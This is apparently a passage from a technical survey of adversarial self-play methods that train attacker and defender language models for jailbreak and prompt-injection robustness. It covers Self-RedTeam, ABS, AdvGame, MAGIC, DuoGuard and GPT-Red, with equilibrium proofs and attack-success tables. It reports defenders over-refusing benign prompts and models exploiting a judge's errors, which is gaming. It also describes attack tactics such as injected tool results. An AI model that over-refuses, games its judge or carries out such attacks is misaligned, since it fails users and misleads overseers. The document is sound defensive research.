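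Jaques reports a reduction in harmful outputs of up to 95 per cent. The largest relative reductions are on plain harmful requests, where most of the models already did well. On WildGuardTest's plain requests, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful outputs fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent.

Liu and colleagues report that the defender's share of harmless replies settled near 100 per cent during training, which they take as a sign that training had approached the safe region their theorem describes. Yet at least 21 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against each finished model. The defender had learned to resist the attacker it trained against but remained much more vulnerable to others. One-step attacks produced a much more extreme version of this pattern in image classifiers.

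The training curves show adaptation. The defender did poorly at first and then improved, while the attacker's success rate fell. But training lasted only 200 updates. By the end, the learning-rate schedule had cut the step size to about a third of its initial value, which would flatten the curves whether or not the players were near an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues checked whether using the same judge for training and testing had exaggerated the gains. The tests with PAIR and X-Teaming used other judges and also showed improvements. Training the 7B model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak further, from 48.9 to 44.1 per cent. The attacks that still succeed therefore matter more to the theorem's guarantee than any bias in the training judge.

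### What self-play adds

To measure how much the learning attacker contributes, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on fixed prompts. They trained both this defender and the self-play one with and without supervised fine-tuning, which also teaches the model to imitate answers it gave before safety training. These are the results for the 14B model, in per cent. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over those of a GPT-4-class model on ordinary requests.

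| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, with fine-tuning | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play produced the safest model, but its ordinary answers became much worse. Fine-tuning restored their quality but lost part of the safety gain. Liu and colleagues recommend the version with fine-tuning, which is also the one in the earlier table.

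The benefit of self-play is less consistent across models. When both methods include fine-tuning, self-play beats defender-only training on eight of nine measures of refusing harmful requests for the 3B model, and on seven for the 14B model and the Llama model without safety training. It does better on only three for the 7B model and two for Llama-3.1-8B. Self-play does better for all five models on the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, but these tests are also the closest to the training set-up, since the seeds come from WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest belongs to the same project as the judge.

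Self-play also increases the number of training samples by half, and the extra prompts are new rather than drawn from a fixed set. None of the comparisons includes a defender trained on new attacks from a frozen attacker, so it's unclear from them how much of the gain comes from the attacker's learning.

The evidence that self-play keeps the attacker's tactics varied is stronger. Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from late in training with each method into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, whereas the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30 per cent. By a measure based on entropy, the self-play attacks were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker.

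The self-play attacker is still far from covering "the entire space of attacks", which Jaques suggests it will eventually do. Five of the 35 tactics account for 99 per cent of its attacks, and the attacks were only about 4 per cent more varied in meaning than those of the model before training. Self-play seems mainly to stop the attacker from narrowing its range of attacks, and does little to expand it.

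### Can the defender simply refuse everything?

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) objects that the theorem's equilibria include useless defenders, such as one that refuses everything. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply scores higher than a refusal, the defender can't do better than always refusing. No attacker can push the score of a defender that always refuses below 0. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

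An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps as much as possible with benign ones, also scores 0 against this attacker, so the scores can't be used to tell the two defenders apart. A benign prompt would reveal the difference, but an attacker free to choose its prompts has no incentive to send one, because the ideal defender would earn a positive score on it. *Reflections and Fragments* proves a similar result for multi-turn conversations when every conversation is malicious.

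The objection holds for the theorem's game, but not under the rewards Self-RedTeam uses in training. Half the seeds are benign, and refusing a benign prompt lowers the defender's reward. With the amounts in the earlier table, a defender that always refuses scores 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on benign ones, or 1 on average. It could raise its average to 2 by answering the benign prompts, so always refusing is not an equilibrium strategy.

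These rewards support a stronger theorem if we ignore the small formatting and labelling rewards and assume the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately. The defender can then earn 2, the maximum, on every prompt by refusing those labelled harmful and giving harmless answers to the rest, so the value of the game is 2. If an equilibrium defender earned less on any prompt the attacker could send, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt more often. The defender must therefore give a top-scoring reply to every such prompt, and can't offset harmful replies to some prompts with good replies to others.

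The result assumes that the judge's labels are correct and that the model can separate every harmful prompt from every benign one. Like the original theorem, it describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it.

Models can still drift towards refusal. Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.4 per cent of WildJailbreak's benign prompts before training. After self-play, it answered 52.8 per cent without private reasoning or fine-tuning, and 93.6 per cent with both. The Llama model without safety training fell from 99.2 to 80.6 per cent even with both. Benign prompts remove the incentive to refuse everything, but a network that learns to refuse more attacks may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also makes half of each defender batch benign.

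### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues also object that the two roles interfere with each other when they share weights. They argue that the updates conflict, so the model settles in a "stagnant middle ground" where it neither attacks nor defends well.

To test this argument, let θ be the shared weights. The defender's objective J is the average score r, and the attacker's objective is −J. The two objectives sum to zero for every θ, so their full gradients with respect to θ also sum to zero. An update that added both gradients would never change the model.

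Self-RedTeam does not use the full gradients. It gives each role credit only for the text that role wrote. Apart from normalisation, clipping and penalties, its update is g + h, where

g = average of r × gradient of the reply's log-probability,

h = average of −r × gradient of the attack's log-probability.

La Malfa and colleagues write this expression too, but call it the sum of the gradients of the two objectives. The defender's full gradient is g − h, because changing θ also changes the attacks, and weaker attacks raise the defender's score. The attacker's full gradient is h − g, so the two sum to zero. The update g + h is generally not zero, so the two roles can still learn.

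Interference between the two roles depends on g·h, the inner product of the defender's gradient g and the attacker's gradient h. After one small step, the new attacker's success against the old defender improves in proportion to ‖h‖² with separate weights and to ‖h‖² + g·h with shared weights. Likewise, the new defender's improvement against the old attacker changes from ‖g‖² to ‖g‖² + g·h. Sharing weights therefore slows improvement in both roles if g·h is negative and speeds it up if g·h is positive.

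La Malfa and colleagues also argue that the shared model learns to avoid attacks it already withstands, and that this keeps it from finding stronger ones. But a policy gradient makes failed attacks less likely whether or not the attacker and defender share weights.

The sign and size of g·h depend on the model and the prompts, so the algebra doesn't determine them. For example, if the two gradients had equal length, a cosine of −0.1 between them would slow each role's improvement by 10 per cent.

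Matching pennies shows what different amounts of overlap would do. As before, the payoff is xy, where x describes the defender and y the attacker. Let one network determine both numbers, and suppose its weights can change either number equally fast. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the direction in θ that raises x fastest and the one that raises y fastest. With infinitely small steps,

x changes at the rate cx − y, and y at the rate x − cy.

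The quantity x² + y² − 2cxy stays constant, so for any c strictly between −1 and 1 the players still circle the equilibrium. Each lap takes 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as with separate weights, or about 2.3 times as long for c = 0.9. The difference is negligible when c is close to zero.

If the overlap is complete, so that x and y are always the same number θ, the defender's update is −ηθ and the attacker's is +ηθ. The updates cancel, and training stops wherever it starts. With the earlier success rate of 50 + 40xy per cent, about 76 per cent of attacks succeed at θ = 0.8, and either player could do better by moving alone. This is a true stagnant middle ground, but a real model has many parameters and separate instructions for each role, which let it behave differently as attacker and defender.

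Liu and colleagues found one clear case of interference between the two roles. In samples from the second half of training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack 25 per cent of the time, apparently because its safety behaviour carried over into the attacker role. The rate was 7 per cent for the Llama model without safety training and at most 0.11 per cent for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, and add that its defender still improved, which is the purpose of training. But a refused attack gives the defender little practice, so some of the training was probably wasted.

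### Separate adapters for the two roles

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the base model and gives each role its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable additions to the model's weight matrices. Each role's updates change only its own adapter. The adapters increase the parameter count by about 1 to 3 per cent, so ABS needs far less memory than two full models.

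With ABS, the two roles can also learn at different speeds. La Malfa and colleagues gave the defender three times the attacker's learning rate, a nominal τ of one-third, whereas the earlier theorems support using a fast attacker.

They compared ABS with Self-RedTeam on three Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
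|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

At 3B, ABS beat Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of refusing harmful requests. At 7B the two were even, and at 14B Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven. If sharing weights made it much harder to learn a defence, ABS should have kept its lead in the larger models. Self-RedTeam also did much worse in these tests than in Liu and colleagues' tests, where its 14B model let through 37.2 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks. The original models scored worse too, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

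The evidence for ABS is stronger for the attacker than for the defender. La Malfa and colleagues tested each method's attacker against the original model and the other method's defender, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-5.4 as the judge. These are the attack success rates in per cent.

| Attacker | Defender | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18 | 9 |
| ABS | Original model | 35 | 24 |
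| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6 | 6 |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17 | 18 |

Against the same original model, the ABS attackers succeed about two to three times as often. La Malfa and colleagues also conclude from the last two rows that Self-RedTeam's defender is much more permissive. But those rows change the attacker as well as the defender, and the ABS attacker was already much stronger. It is fairer to compare how far each defender lowers the success rate of the attacker it faced. At 3B, Self-RedTeam's defender cuts that rate by about half, from 35 to 17 per cent, and the ABS defender cuts it by two-thirds, from 18 to 6 per cent. At 7B, the reductions are a quarter for Self-RedTeam and a third for ABS. The ABS defender still does better, but the gap is smaller than in the raw rates.

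It is also unclear how much of the attackers' advantage comes from separating the roles. ABS trains small adapters, while Self-RedTeam trains all the weights, and their learning rates differ. A run with one adapter shared by both roles would have isolated the effect of separating the roles. GPT-5.4's analysis of the attacks found that the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack, so part of the gap at that size comes from this failure to write attacks.

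Separate weights do not guarantee stable training either. With a larger adapter, the 7B model was usable after 50 steps, but by step 100 its training had collapsed and it answered only 3 per cent of harmless test prompts. La Malfa and colleagues describe a typical collapse in which the model fills its output with exclamation marks.

*Reflections and Fragments* extends ABS to attacks over several turns. On requests held out from training, training the defender, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, cut an untrained attacker's success rate from 17 to 8 per cent. The trained attacker succeeded against the original Qwen model 29 per cent of the time. But even with the roles separated, refusals of benign WildJailbreak prompts rose from 1.4 to 6.7 per cent for Qwen and from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent for Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

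Other teams, including Wen and colleagues, avoid shared weights by training two separate models. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also do this in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which introduced AdvGame.

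## AdvGame and MAGIC: updating together or taking long turns

AdvGame and MAGIC both train separate attacker and defender models, but on different schedules. In AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, both models learn at every step. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues freeze one model while they train the other. The two methods are also designed to reach different equilibria.

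| | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Both models update at every step | 15 steps for the defender, then 15 for the attacker |
| Rewards | Not zero-sum | Zero-sum, plus a formatting reward for the attacker |
| Judge | Compares two texts | Labels one reply at a time |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.1 | 0 |
| Models that write the training texts | Moving averages of the weights | Current models |
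| Equilibrium named | A unique Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |

### How AdvGame rewards its two models

Each AdvGame step starts from a batch of harmful and benign seed requests. The attacker rewrites each seed as two prompts, and a language-model judge checks that each prompt keeps the seed's meaning. The defender then writes two replies to each prompt that passes. It sees only the prompt, not the seed or its label.

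The defender is rewarded for complying with benign seeds and for deflecting harmful ones, which means offering safe, related information. The attacker is rewarded when the defender does the reverse, complying with harmful seeds and deflecting benign ones. Paulus and colleagues chose these swapped rewards because a zero-sum attacker could win too easily by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a useful answer. With swapped rewards, gibberish is bad for both players.

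The judge sees two replies side by side and picks the better one, since language models compare texts more reliably than they score them. To turn these choices into rewards, AdvGame assumes that the first reply wins with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ is the sigmoid function and R₁ and R₂ are the replies' unseen rewards. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only the winner w and the loser l:

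loss = −log σ(β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]).

Here π is the trained model's probability of writing a text and π_ref is the reference model's. Lowering the loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. In theory, DPO has the same solution as maximising the reward minus β times the KL penalty. The attacker trains on its two prompts in the same way, except that the judge compares the better of the two replies to one prompt with the better of the two replies to the other. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly better defender than the current one.

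Copies of the two models, with weights that are moving averages of the trained weights, generate all the training texts and are also the models that training returns. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that an average keeps 95 per cent of its old value at each step and so reflects roughly the last 20 steps. Their printed formula instead takes 95 per cent of each new average from the newest weights, which would leave almost no averaging. The normal meaning fits their results better, because averaging had a large effect.

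### The argument for a unique equilibrium

Suppose the defender can set its answer to each prompt separately. For a prompt a written from seed s, its best strategy gives reply b a probability

π*(b) proportional to π_ref(b | a) × exp(R(s, a, b)/β).

The attacker's strategy does not appear in this formula because the attacker affects how often each prompt occurs, but not which reply to it is best. Once the defender plays π*, the attacker faces an ordinary maximisation problem, which also has a single solution because of the KL penalty. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

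The penalty also keeps the equilibrium attacker from dropping any faithful prompt that the reference attacker could write, so the defender still has to handle those prompts. It also keeps the defender from eliminating bad replies entirely, but with β = 0.1 this matters little when the judge is confident. If the judge prefers deflection to compliance 90 per cent of the time, the equilibrium multiplies the odds of deflection by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

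Under this assumption the players have no reason to circle. Let g₁ and g₂, both between 0 and 1, measure how well the defender guards against role-play and encoded text, and let q be the share of attacks that use role-play. The harm is

q(1 − g₁) + (1 − q)(1 − g₂).

As long as the attacker uses both styles, a defender that can adjust g₁ and g₂ separately gains by raising both, whatever the value of q. Both rise to 1 and stay there.

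The gap between the Nash and Stackelberg defenders mostly disappears too. In a zero-sum game, the order of moves makes no difference when the defender can set each reply separately. With swapped rewards, a defender that commits first can sometimes gain by steering the attacker towards prompts the defender handles better. Suppose the attacker has two prompts. The defender's best reply to the first, a borderline prompt, is a partial answer, which gives the defender 0.8 and the attacker 0.1. The second prompt gives the defender 1 and the attacker 0. The attacker sends the borderline prompt. If the defender had committed to refusing that prompt, which would give the defender 0.7 and the attacker −0.1, the attacker would have sent the other one and the defender would have earned 1.

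### Where the argument fails

A real defender uses one set of weights for all prompts. In the extreme case, any improvement in guarding against one style causes an equal loss against the other, so g₁ + g₂ = 1 and the harm becomes q(1 − g₁) + (1 − q)g₁. The slope of the harm in g₁ is 1 − 2q, so whether the defender should raise or lower g₁ again depends on the attacker, and the game is matching pennies.

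Shared weights also make gaps in the attacks more harmful. If the attacker uses only role-play, the defender gets no training signal about encoded text. With separate settings, g₂ would stay where it started, but with shared weights it falls to 0 as g₁ rises to 1.

Even if the defender could set every answer separately, the argument would still have a gap, because the formula for π* depends on the seed, which the defender never sees. Paulus and colleagues note that the defender has to infer the seed from the prompt. For example, a question about opening a lock without a key could come from a seed about a burglar or one about a locked-out tenant, and the right reply depends on how often the attacker writes that question for each seed.

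Suppose two wordings, A and B, both fit either seed. The attacker uses A for a share u of harmful seeds and a share v of benign ones, and B for the rest. The defender deflects A with probability d_A and B with probability d_B. With equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds, the share of wrong replies is

½ + ½(v − u)(d_A − d_B).

This is matching pennies again. If the defender deflects A and answers B, the attacker sends benign requests as A and harmful ones as B. The defender then does better by answering A and deflecting B, so the attacker switches too. The judge's check on meaning limits how many prompts are this ambiguous, and a strong enough KL penalty would damp the cycle.

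### DuoGuard's convergence proof

In DuoGuard, the defender's best reply openly depends on the attacker. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, train a small classifier to flag harmful text in four languages. The attacker is a generator that rewrites labelled examples so that the classifier gets them wrong. The classifier's best estimate that a text is harmful is

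H/(H + B),

where H and B are the rates at which the generator produces that text from harmful and benign examples.

The payoff is the classifier's log loss minus β times the generator's KL penalty. It is convex in the classifier's probabilities and concave in the generator's, so a Nash equilibrium exists. Deng and colleagues also prove that if each player repeatedly switches to its best reply, the pair converges linearly to the equilibrium when

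4/(αβδγ^(1 + 1/β)) < 1.

The proof assumes a finite set of texts and a uniform distribution over the original examples. It also assumes that the classifier gives each label a probability of at least γ, and that the generator produces every text with an overall probability of at least α. The constant δ is a lower bound on the sum that normalises the generator's probabilities, and it is about 1 when β is large.

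These conditions are restrictive. With 1,000 possible texts, α can be at most 0.001, and if γ is 0.01, β must exceed about 400,000. Under a penalty that strong, the generator could change the relative probability of any two texts by only about 0.001 per cent from the reference model, so the proof covers an attacker that barely learns. Training might still converge with a much smaller β, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

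The practical algorithm also differs from the one in the proof. At each iteration, Deng and colleagues retrain the classifier from scratch on the original data plus every mistake found so far. The classifier therefore learns from a mixture of past generators instead of responding optimally to the latest one, which may help prevent cycling. Their classifier, with half a billion parameters, reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, which has 8 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues report improvement over two iterations, which is too few to test for linear convergence.

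### What made AdvGame's defender safer

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for up to 1,000 steps or 48 hours. With Qwen, they also tested removing parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the percentage of fixed attacks that succeeded. HarmBench's attacks come from published jailbreak methods, and DAN's are jailbreaks that people have shared online.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
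|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker halves the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but makes little difference on HarmBench. Averaging and side-by-side judging matter more than training the attacker on all three tests.

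Averaging makes the circling in matching pennies worse, because each player reacts to where its opponent used to be. If each player responds to a moving average of the other's position, with a decay rate of 0.95, simultaneous updates and η = 0.01, the distance from equilibrium roughly triples on every lap, compared with growth of 3 per cent without averaging. The averaged positions end up almost as far from equilibrium as the current ones. The benefit of averaging in AdvGame therefore probably comes from smoothing noisy updates rather than from stopping the players from circling. Paulus and colleagues similarly suggest that models without averaging may overfit to recent changes.

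Averaging does not help every update rule. Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO, the group-based policy gradient that MAGIC uses. Its training curves fluctuated widely, and the defender's validation reward eventually fell. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 22.3 to 55.6 per cent when averaged models wrote the training texts. GRPO works best on texts that the current model just wrote, whereas DPO can learn from another model's texts. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning or reward design might improve GRPO's results.

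Reward curves were a poor guide to safety. When the judge scored replies one at a time, both players appeared to earn higher validation rewards than in full AdvGame, yet the trained defender was much less safe. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues suggested may be because the models were exploiting its mistakes. A reward curve that rises and levels off could therefore mean that the players have converged on exploiting the judge's mistakes.

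The trained defenders were strongest against attacks similar to those they were trained against. For Qwen, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent, and the rate for TAP, which searches a tree of rewritten prompts, fell from 48.8 to 10.0 per cent. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find strings that are often unreadable, fell from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4 per cent. AdvGame's penalty keeps its attacker close to readable text, so even a perfect equilibrium of its game would not guarantee protection against GCG.

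The Llama defender had larger weaknesses. The success rate of DAN attacks fell only from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent, and the share of benign WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered dropped from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to the Llama attacker, which covered a narrower range of prompts and so gave the defender too little training on benign prompts that look like attacks.

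### MAGIC's equilibrium and its safety guarantee

Let r_D(a, b) and r_A(a, b) be the defender's and the attacker's rewards when the attacker sends prompt a and the defender gives reply b. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if:

1. for every possible prompt a, the defender's replies maximise the average of r_D(a, b);
2. the attacker's prompts maximise the average of r_A(a, b), given those replies.

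A Nash equilibrium requires the first condition only for prompts that the attacker actually sends.

Wen and colleagues call a reply safe if r_D is at least 0, and assume that every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal. They prove that a defender in a subgame-perfect equilibrium never gives an unsafe reply. Such a defender must best-respond to every prompt, and giving a lower-scoring reply even some of the time would reduce its average score. It therefore gives only replies with the highest r_D available for that prompt, which is at least 0 because a safe reply exists.

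This guarantee is stronger than the one for Self-RedTeam, which bounds only the average score on each prompt. It would not hold with AdvGame's KL penalty, which keeps the probability of every reply the reference model might give above zero. MAGIC's loss function also includes a KL term, but Wen and colleagues set its weight to 0.

MAGIC's rewards fit the theorem well. They have the same form as Self-RedTeam's, but harmlessness counts for 1 point and the choice between refusing and answering counts for 0.5. A harmful answer to a benign seed therefore scores −0.5, instead of the 0 it would score with equal weights, so the theorem rules it out. As in Self-RedTeam's training game, refusing everything is not optimal. But the refusal reward depends on the seed's label, so ambiguous prompts cause the same difficulty as in AdvGame.

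### The MAGIC algorithm

Some models refuse to write attacks, so training begins with a warm-up. Wen and colleagues fine-tune the attacker on rewritten prompts that use 20 strategies, together with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied for the harmful examples. The game then proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the attacker and train the defender for 15 steps. The attacker writes one prompt per seed, the defender writes four replies, and GRPO reinforces the better ones.
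2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker for 15 steps. The attacker writes four prompts per seed, the defender answers each once, and GRPO reinforces the more successful prompts.
3. Repeat. The schedule allowed 300 steps, but Wen and colleagues stopped at step 200.

If the 200 steps count both players' turns, the run contained about 13 turns in total.

### Can a frozen defender stand in for a best response?

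Wen and colleagues use the frozen defender as a proxy for the ideal one. The attacker doesn't need a Stackelberg leader's usual response term, because the frozen defender already replies to every prompt the attacker tries. But the second equilibrium condition requires the best possible replies, and 15 steps of training can't ensure that. The attacker may learn to exploit weaknesses that the defender would soon have lost. Such attacks are still useful training data, but they may not be the attacker's equilibrium strategy.

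The first condition is even harder to meet because it covers every possible prompt, while the defender trains only on prompts the attacker sends. The defender's replies to other prompts improve only if it generalises well, which the algorithm doesn't guarantee.

Tests with other attackers show how far the trained defender is from a best response. On requests from WildJailbreak, the trained 7B Qwen defender gave harmful replies to 9.0 per cent of prompts from MAGIC's own attacker. On HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies, succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time. X-Teaming, with ten strategies per request, succeeded on 85.4 per cent of requests, down from 94.9 per cent before training. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, all these rates would be zero apart from the judges' errors.

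Wen and colleagues also used 320 HarmBench requests to test attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, which can reveal cycling. They report that the attacker improved early on, the defender then adapted, and the game gradually settled into an equilibrium. The test includes only attackers from the same run, so it can show that training has slowed, but not that the defender gives its best reply to every prompt.

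### Turn length as a timescale ratio

When turns are short and both models have the same step size, the timescale ratio τ is roughly the number of attacker steps per defender step, so MAGIC's nominal ratio is 1.

The length of the turns matters as well as their ratio. In matching pennies, a player's gradient stays constant while the opponent is frozen, so k steps of size η have the same effect as one alternating step of size kη. With η = 0.01, turns of 15 steps act like steps of 0.15, and the players circle the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance. With η = 0.1, the same turns act like steps of 1.5, and the distance varies by a factor of up to 2.6. At that step size, turns of 20 steps or more would send the players out to the boundary.

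Game A shows another limit. Its local minimax point requires τ above about 2, and the table gives the turn lengths at which training settles at that point when η = 0.01.

| Attacker steps per defender step | Defender turns that let training settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 4 | up to 52 steps |
| Enough for a complete best reply | up to 25 steps |

Training fails when the attacker and defender take turns of equal length, however long those turns are. Training the attacker more thoroughly helps only if the defender's turns stay short. In a long turn against a fixed attack, the defender changes too much before the attacker is updated, as the linear image classifiers did when they took several steps per attack.

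In MAGIC's subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender replies to the attacker, so the defender should have the long turns. But the order is reversed at deployment, where the attacker replies to the defender, so training for deployment should give the long turns to the attacker instead.

Neither paper isolates the effect of turn length. With Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame's defender let through 8.5 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks and MAGIC's let through 19.8 per cent, but the papers used different judges for these tests, and the methods differ in much more than their schedules. Without averaging, AdvGame's defender let through 49.5 per cent, so updating both models together is not enough by itself to achieve the lower rate.

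Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, a loop with much longer turns that retrains the defender from scratch in each of two rounds. The resulting defender let through 0.1 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks but answered only 11.2 per cent of the benign prompts. Long defender turns could cause this kind of overreaction, although LifelongSA also uses a different training method and a slightly older Llama model.

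### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

In MAGIC's ablation, Wen and colleagues trained one Qwen defender against a frozen copy of the warmed-up attacker, and another against an attacker that started from the base model without the warm-up and kept learning. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on ordinary requests. All figures are percentages.

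| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 33.7 |
| Frozen, warmed-up attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker, no warm-up | 8.0 | 87.6 | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 33.2 |

Training against a frozen attacker produced a safer defender than full MAGIC did on eight of nine measures of refusing harmful requests. The learning attacker mainly made the defender more helpful, probably because the attacker also learned to write benign prompts that trigger refusals. In a variant with no attacker, the defender answered only 49.6 per cent of the benign WildJailbreak prompts.

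As with AdvGame, other loops produced safer defenders when the attacker kept learning. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) reports that freezing the attacker raised the attack success rate by 12.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and it levelled off around the fourth. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains AI agents, every reported measure was better with a learning attacker than with a frozen one. The frozen attacker also wrote new tasks throughout training, so new tasks alone do not explain the gain.

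A higher success rate doesn't always mean a better attacker. In each of three long cycles, *CHASE* (2026) trains the attacker against the latest defender and then hardens the defender against the successful attacks. Over the three cycles, the attacker's average success rate rose from 51 to 76 per cent, but its successful attacks became less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5.

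Long attacker turns can also narrow the range of attacks. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much an attacker's prompts for the same request varied. One run updated the defender after every two attacker updates, and another kept the defender frozen, which is equivalent to one endless attacker turn. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker kept 89 per cent of its original variety against the learning defender and 50 per cent against the frozen one. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

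Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to a reward that counts only success. Prompts that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so training kept reinforcing the same kinds of attack. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the pattern is general, safety teams face a tradeoff, because the attacker needs long turns to approach its best reply, but longer turns may expose the defender to fewer kinds of attack.

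## GPT-Red: one attacker against many defenders

An attacker that trains for a long time against a single defender tends to repeat the few attacks that work. OpenAI tried to prevent this by training one attacker, GPT-Red, against many defenders. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and its training is the largest published run of this kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

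GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues call an injection indirect if it sits in material an AI agent reads, and direct if a lower-ranking message, usually the user's, is meant to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's. A smaller part of the training involves jailbreaks.

### What happens in one training step

Most tasks begin as ordinary work for the defender, such as answering a question from search results. OpenAI already used many of these tasks to train its models, and the loop turns them into contests:

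1. The loop picks a task and a defender.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the result of one tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them out on the defender and submits one. The loop discards the trial exchanges.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. A rejected attack earns nothing.
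5. The loop inserts the submitted attack, and the defender continues its work from that point.
6. The loop computes a reward for each player.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both players.

The rules limit the attacker to what a real outsider could do. It may change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it normally sees only the user's latest message and the original text of the item it may change.

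The attacker's and defender's rewards are often not opposites. In an indirect injection, the attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one by ignoring the attack and finishing the original task. The defender therefore gains nothing from refusing everything, and if it resists the injection but botches the task, both players can end up without a reward. Direct injections often have symmetric rewards, which a program assigns by checking who succeeded. Jailbreak tasks are also close to zero-sum, since the attacker tries to raise a harm score that the defender tries to lower.

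### Three training runs

OpenAI trained models in three different set-ups, and evidence from one does not automatically apply to the others.

| Run | Attacker | Defender | Which player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled self-play | A model without refusal training | A smaller GPT-5-series model | Both |
| Final GPT-Red run | GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5's weights | Many past models, up to GPT-5.5 | The attacker, and possibly the defenders |
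| GPT-5.6's training | The finished GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | The defender |

The second row is uncertain because Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders in two ways. In the abstract, they describe defenders that train at the same time as the attacker, but in their account of the final run, they list past models and don't mention updating them. If those models stayed frozen, GPT-Red was trained to maximise its average success against fixed opponents. That is an ordinary optimisation problem, so training could end at a poor local optimum, but the attacker would not cycle in response to changing defenders.

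According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red finished training before it wrote the injections that GPT-5.6 trained on in the third run. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker whose weights no longer changed.

### What the dips in the success rate mean

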